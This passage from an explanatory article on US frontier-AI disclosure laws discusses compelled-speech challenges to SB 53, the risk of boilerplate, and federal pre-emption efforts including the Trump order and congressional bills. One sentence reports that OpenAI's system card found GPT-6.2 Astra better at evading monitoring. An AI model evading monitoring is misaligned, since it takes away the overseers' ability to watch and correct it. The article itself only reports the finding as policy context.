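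Compelled speech challenges are a bigger threat to disclosure laws. American courts usually let a state require businesses to publish plain facts about their products, but they are much stricter about opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Unlike a model's release date, which is plainly a fact, an assessment of whether the model could help kill 50 people contains a lot of judgement, and a company could argue that the state is making it speak on a controversial subject.

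California could reply that the company chooses its own thresholds, reaches its own conclusion and is describing the safety of something it sells. That reply seems good, though it isn't certain to win. If the state lost, the damage might be limited, because SB 53 lets the rest of the law stand when a court strikes down one part. Confidential reports to officials would probably be easier to defend than public ones.

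Some people worry that compulsory disclosure will produce boilerplate. Grossman saw this happen in securities law, where fear of lawsuits filled documents with irrelevant warnings. A lawyer reviewing a system card might now delete an admission of low confidence, like the one in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, because an opponent could quote it in court. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this pressure. The November cards still contained damaging admissions, such as OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring, so the law has not yet stopped companies from being candid.

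Even some groups that usually distrust regulation support disclosure laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors SB 53 over the bill Newsom vetoed, but says its value will depend on how the state carries it out.

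### Congress and the states

The federal government could end state disclosure laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of reduced broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block it. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to pass no rules of its own and tell the states not to pass any.

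SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Illinois will do the same only if the federal rule includes independent audits. The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 would probably not qualify, since the order requires neither audits nor incident reports.

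In a June 2026 blueprint, analysed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three state laws into federal law, pre-empt the states and strengthen CAISI. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard. At about the same time as the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

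Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much stricter bill in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe at least $365 million.

A single national rule would be simpler for companies and would cover every state's residents. It would also set the standard at whatever Congress could agree on. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, but states have been adding to one another's laws. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added the audit. If Congress copied California's version and pre-empted the others before 2028, the Illinois audit requirement would end before any audit had been done.
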